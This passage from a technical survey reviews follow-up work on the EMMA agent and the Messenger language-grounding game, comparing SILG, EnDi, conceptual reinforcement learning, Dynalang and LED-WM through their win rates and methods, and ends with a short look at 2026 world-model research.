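Later researchers kept EMMA's central idea of matching each entity to the sentence that describes it, and beat EMMA's scores in stages 1 and 3. In stage 2, EMMA's 85% from 2021 is still higher than the scores of two newer models, although only EMMA had trained on stage 1 first. Stage 3 remains hard, and the better of the two newer models wins about 35% of unseen games. On Messenger-WM, a model that learns without expert demonstrations now scores higher than EMMA-LWM, the previous leader.

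### EMMA's attention in other games

*SILG* (Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues, 2021) tested whether EMMA's attention was useful outside Messenger. Hanjie and Narasimhan were among its authors, so the test was not independent. SILG puts five environments behind one interface: Messenger, RTFM, the dungeon game NetHack, household tasks described in text, and a navigation task based on street photographs. The researchers designed one network for all five and trained it separately on each. They then added features from recent papers, including EMMA's attention, to see which helped.

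Without these additions, the network won no unseen games in stage 1 of Messenger, the only stage tested. It had memorized which entities played which roles in training. EMMA's attention reduced this problem, but even the best version, which combined all the additions, won only 31% of unseen games, compared with 85% for EMMA itself.

In other environments, EMMA's attention made the network worse at learning even the training games. EMMA replaces each symbol with a blend of sentences, so it loses any information about an entity that isn't in the text. This does little harm in Messenger, where every entity has its own sentence. But the text in SILG's version of NetHack averages nine words and leaves out most of what is on the map. In RTFM, the agent has to combine several sentences to know how to deal with one monster. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the attention caused trouble in "most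 environments", but they could add it only to Messenger, RTFM and NetHack, because SILG's other two environments had no suitable entities, so the negative result comes from just RTFM and NetHack.

EMMA's attention was more useful in a game closer to the original Messenger. *Entity Divider with Language Grounding in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version in which two agents must collect two messages and deliver them to two goals. Its model, EnDi, uses EMMA's attention to read the manual. Each agent then chooses which entities to deal with and ignores the rest. It also learns to predict its partner's moves, which makes the two less likely to go after the same message.

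In training, EMMA alone won 57%, 4% and 2% of games in the three stages of this version, while EnDi won 99%, 81% and 25%. On unseen games, EnDi won 79%, 52% and 11%. These figures aren't comparable with those for the original game, because Ding and colleagues defined their own stages. For example, entities in their stage 2 move at random. But EnDi's results show that EMMA's way of reading the manual can work for two agents if something else helps them divide the task.

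### Penalizing the entity's identity

EMMA's later layers could still learn that mages tend to be enemies, because the value vector for "the mage is the enemy" can encode the name as well as the role. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*. Their network also uses attention to produce a vector for each entity, which they call a concept. They penalize the network if the concept reveals which entity it came from, so that it will represent something like "enemy" instead of "mage".

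The penalty uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

I(e; c) = E[log (p(e, c) / (p(e)p(c)))]

Suppose mages and ships are equally common. If every mage is an enemy and every ship is a goal, each of the two pairs has probability 1/2, while p(e)p(c) is 1/4. The ratio of these is 2, so the mutual information is log 2, or one bit, and knowing the role is enough to identify the entity. If mages and ships are each enemies half the time and goals the other half, the ratio is 1 and the mutual information is zero.

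The network can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so Peng and colleagues train a small second network to predict the concept from the entity. The penalty is larger when this second network assigns a higher probability to an entity's own concept than to concepts from other entities. Another penalty removes details of the text that the policy doesn't need.

The identity penalty needs a moderate weight. Some entities never have certain roles in Messenger's training games, so even a vector that contained only the role would reveal something about the entity. Too strong a penalty could therefore erase some information about the role along with the entity's identity.

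Conceptual reinforcement learning won 88%, 76% and 32% of unseen games in stages 1, 2 and 3, without a curriculum. Most of the improvement came from the two penalties, since the model did about as well as earlier ones when Peng and colleagues removed them. On RTFM, starting from what it had learned on the simplest version, the method won 86% of games on the hardest, compared with 40% for txt2π.

Peng and colleagues also trained EMMA on stage 2 without a curriculum. It won 96% of the training games, although Hanjie and colleagues had reported that it couldn't learn them this way. A difference in training length or settings might explain the disagreement. On unseen games, EMMA won only 45%, with a spread of 12 points across runs. With the curriculum, it had won 95% of training games and 85% of unseen games. If the newer result is right, EMMA can learn the stage 2 training games without the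 curriculum but needs it to generalize, perhaps because it learns the names first in the short games of stage 1.

### A world model without explicit matching

*Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dynalang, which has no built-in mechanism for matching sentences to entities. At each time step, Dynalang receives an image and a token of text, usually a word or part of one. It compresses both into an internal state, learns to predict the next state, and trains its policy on those predictions. The researchers proposed that many kinds of language, not just instructions, help an agent predict what will happen. For example, a household robot can use the statement "I put the bowls away" to predict what it will see when it opens the cabinet.

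On Messenger's training games, Dynalang learned faster than EMMA and scored higher. It also made progress on stage 3, where EMMA and two general-purpose agents learned almost nothing. Because Dynalang learns by prediction, Lin and colleagues could also train it on text alone before it played. Training on two million short stories written by GPT-4 improved its performance on stage 2, although the stories were unrelated to the game.

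The comparison with EMMA used two runs and covered only training games, so it did not show whether Dynalang could play a new game from its manual. Nguyen and Lee tested this using the published code and settings, and Dynalang won almost no unseen games. Their table lists win rates of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 for the three stages but does not make clear whether these are fractions or percentages. Even at 3% or 4%, Dynalang did about as badly as an agent moving at random, which won 7.8%, 2.1% and 1.6% of training games in the 2021 tests.

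Nguyen and Lee suspect that Dynalang failed because nothing in its design links each sentence to an entity. That is plausible, but their own model differs from Dynalang in other ways. For example, Dynalang has a component that reconstructs the agent's observations, which Nguyen and Lee removed from their model because they found that it harmed generalization. The comparison therefore can't show how much of Dynalang's failure came from not linking sentences to entities.

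### Adding movement to the query

Nguyen and Lee's model, LED-WM (Language-aware Encoder for Dreamer World Model), builds on the DreamerV3 world model, as Dynalang does. It adds attention similar to EMMA's, but includes each entity's movement history in the query. As in Dynalang, the policy trains on the world model's predictions.

Early in training, the agent loses nearly every game, so the world model gets few examples of winning. Later, the agent wins so often that defeats become rare. Nguyen and Lee compensate by multiplying part of the training loss for each game by √(N/n), where N is the number of stored games and n is the number with the same total reward. If 100 of 10,000 stored games are wins, each win has a weight of 10. If 6,400 of the stored games are wins, each has a weight of 1.25.

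LED-WM won 100% of unseen games in stage 1, 51.6% in stage 2 and 35% in stage 3. The stage 2 result seems surprising, since LED-WM has more information about movement than EMMA. It won 96.6% of another set of unseen stage 2 games, which also gave entities new roles but kept the mixture of movements from training. The 45-point difference is probably due to the new mixtures of movements in the first set.

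The movement record may even have done harm here. In the stage 2 training games, every entity moves differently, so a model can often match sentences to entities by movement without learning the names well. That strategy fails in a test game with three chasers. EMMA can't use it because its query contains only the entity's symbol. Nguyen and Lee instead attribute conceptual reinforcement learning's better stage 2 results, compared with LED-WM, to its protection against memorized roles and other biases in the training data.

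LED-WM's results on Messenger-WM fit the explanation based on movement. The training games there include several mixtures of movements, and LED-WM coped well with new ones:

| Average return on Messenger-WM | NewCombo | NewAttr | NewAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA-LWM, best result | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| LED-WM | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

A return of 1.16 means that LED-WM won between 83% and 86% of its NewAll games, compared with 56% to 65% for EMMA-LWM's agents. That return is also higher than the 0.91 that Zhang and colleagues' agents reached with the oracle's standardized descriptions, so something besides misreading must have held EMMA-LWM's agents back.

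LED-WM and EMMA-LWM learned under very different conditions. LED-WM gathered 10 million steps of its own experience and trained one policy on many games before the test. EMMA-LWM learned from recorded games, and its agents started untrained in each test game, with an expert to help them. Nguyen and Lee took EMMA-LWM's scores from the 2024 paper and didn't compare how accurately the two models predicted the game. Their result shows that LED-WM plays better as a complete system, but not necessarily that its world model predicts more accurately.

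They also tried letting the agent practise for a particular game before playing it, as Zhang and colleagues had done, but without an expert. Given the manual and the opening board, LED-WM simulated 60 games. If the average score was too low, the policy trained on more simulated games for 2,000 updates. The extra practice made little difference. In stage 2 games with familiar mixtures of movements, the average return rose from 1.448 to 1.451. In stage 3, it rose from −0.11 to −0.01, but the spread across runs after practice was 0.12.

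### Comparing the published scores

These are the win rates on unseen games of the original Messenger:

| Model | Curriculum | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, 2021 results | Yes | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| EMMA, tested by Peng and colleagues | No | – | 45% | – |
| Best shared network in SILG | No | 31% | – | – |
| Conceptual reinforcement learning | No | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| Dynalang, tested by Nguyen and Lee | No | 3% or less | 4% or less | 3% or less |
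| LED-WM | No | 100% | 51.6% | 35% |

For EMMA with a curriculum, Nguyen and Lee's comparison mistakenly lists scores on the training games (88%, 95% and 22%) instead of the test scores above. Correcting this reduces EMMA's lead in stage 2, but it is still nine points ahead of conceptual reinforcement learning and 33 ahead of LED-WM. Since neither of those models used a curriculum, the scores don't show which design would be best with the same training.

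Their row for EMMA without a curriculum is also misleading. The 45% for stage 2 is the newer result, but the 10% for stage 3 matches the 2021 score, which EMMA achieved after training on the easier stages. The newer models therefore beat EMMA in stage 3 with less help.

The step limits also differed. Nguyen and Lee list a limit of 32 steps for stages 2 and 3, while the original limits were 64 and 128. LED-WM may have won fewer games as a result. They also found two faults in Messenger's code. The agent can collide with an entity in a different cell, and touching two enemies at once in stage 3 deducts two points instead of one. They judged that neither fault mattered much.

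Given these differences, the three-point gap between the two newer models in stage 3 is too small to mean much. Both still score far below the 2021 model with the true links, which reached 80%. LED-WM has closed a little over a third of the gap between EMMA and that model.

None of these papers tested a large language model as a player. Those that used pretrained language models used them to turn text into vectors. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a current AI system would play. Such a system would already know that a crook is a thief, but it would still have to work out which symbol stood for the thief.

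### World models and language in 2026

By 2026, researchers were combining language and world models in systems that work from camera images. Wu and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2026 that gives each system a single score, based on how often its plans succeed and how closely they follow a reference path. Their agent, Tiresias, scored 63 out of 100 on new episodes from familiar data sources and 51 on unfamiliar sources, one of which shows an all-terrain vehicle crossing mud and rocks. These unfamiliar sources test whether an agent can cope with new surroundings, whereas Messenger gives familiar things new roles.

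Tiresias's simulator receives the instruction as well as the planned path. When Wu and colleagues withheld the instruction from the simulator, the success rate of the agent's plans fell from 60% to 54%.

*World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that writes out its next subtask, predicts a future camera image and chooses its movements. On four long tasks that required the robot to remember what it had already tried, it succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% without training on the written subtasks. On a separate set of two-armed tasks, removing the training on image prediction lowered success only slightly, from 92.9% to 91.0%.

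Both papers use language to give the system instructions or to record its plan. Neither paper tests whether a simulator changes its predictions correctly when someone describes a change in how the world works.
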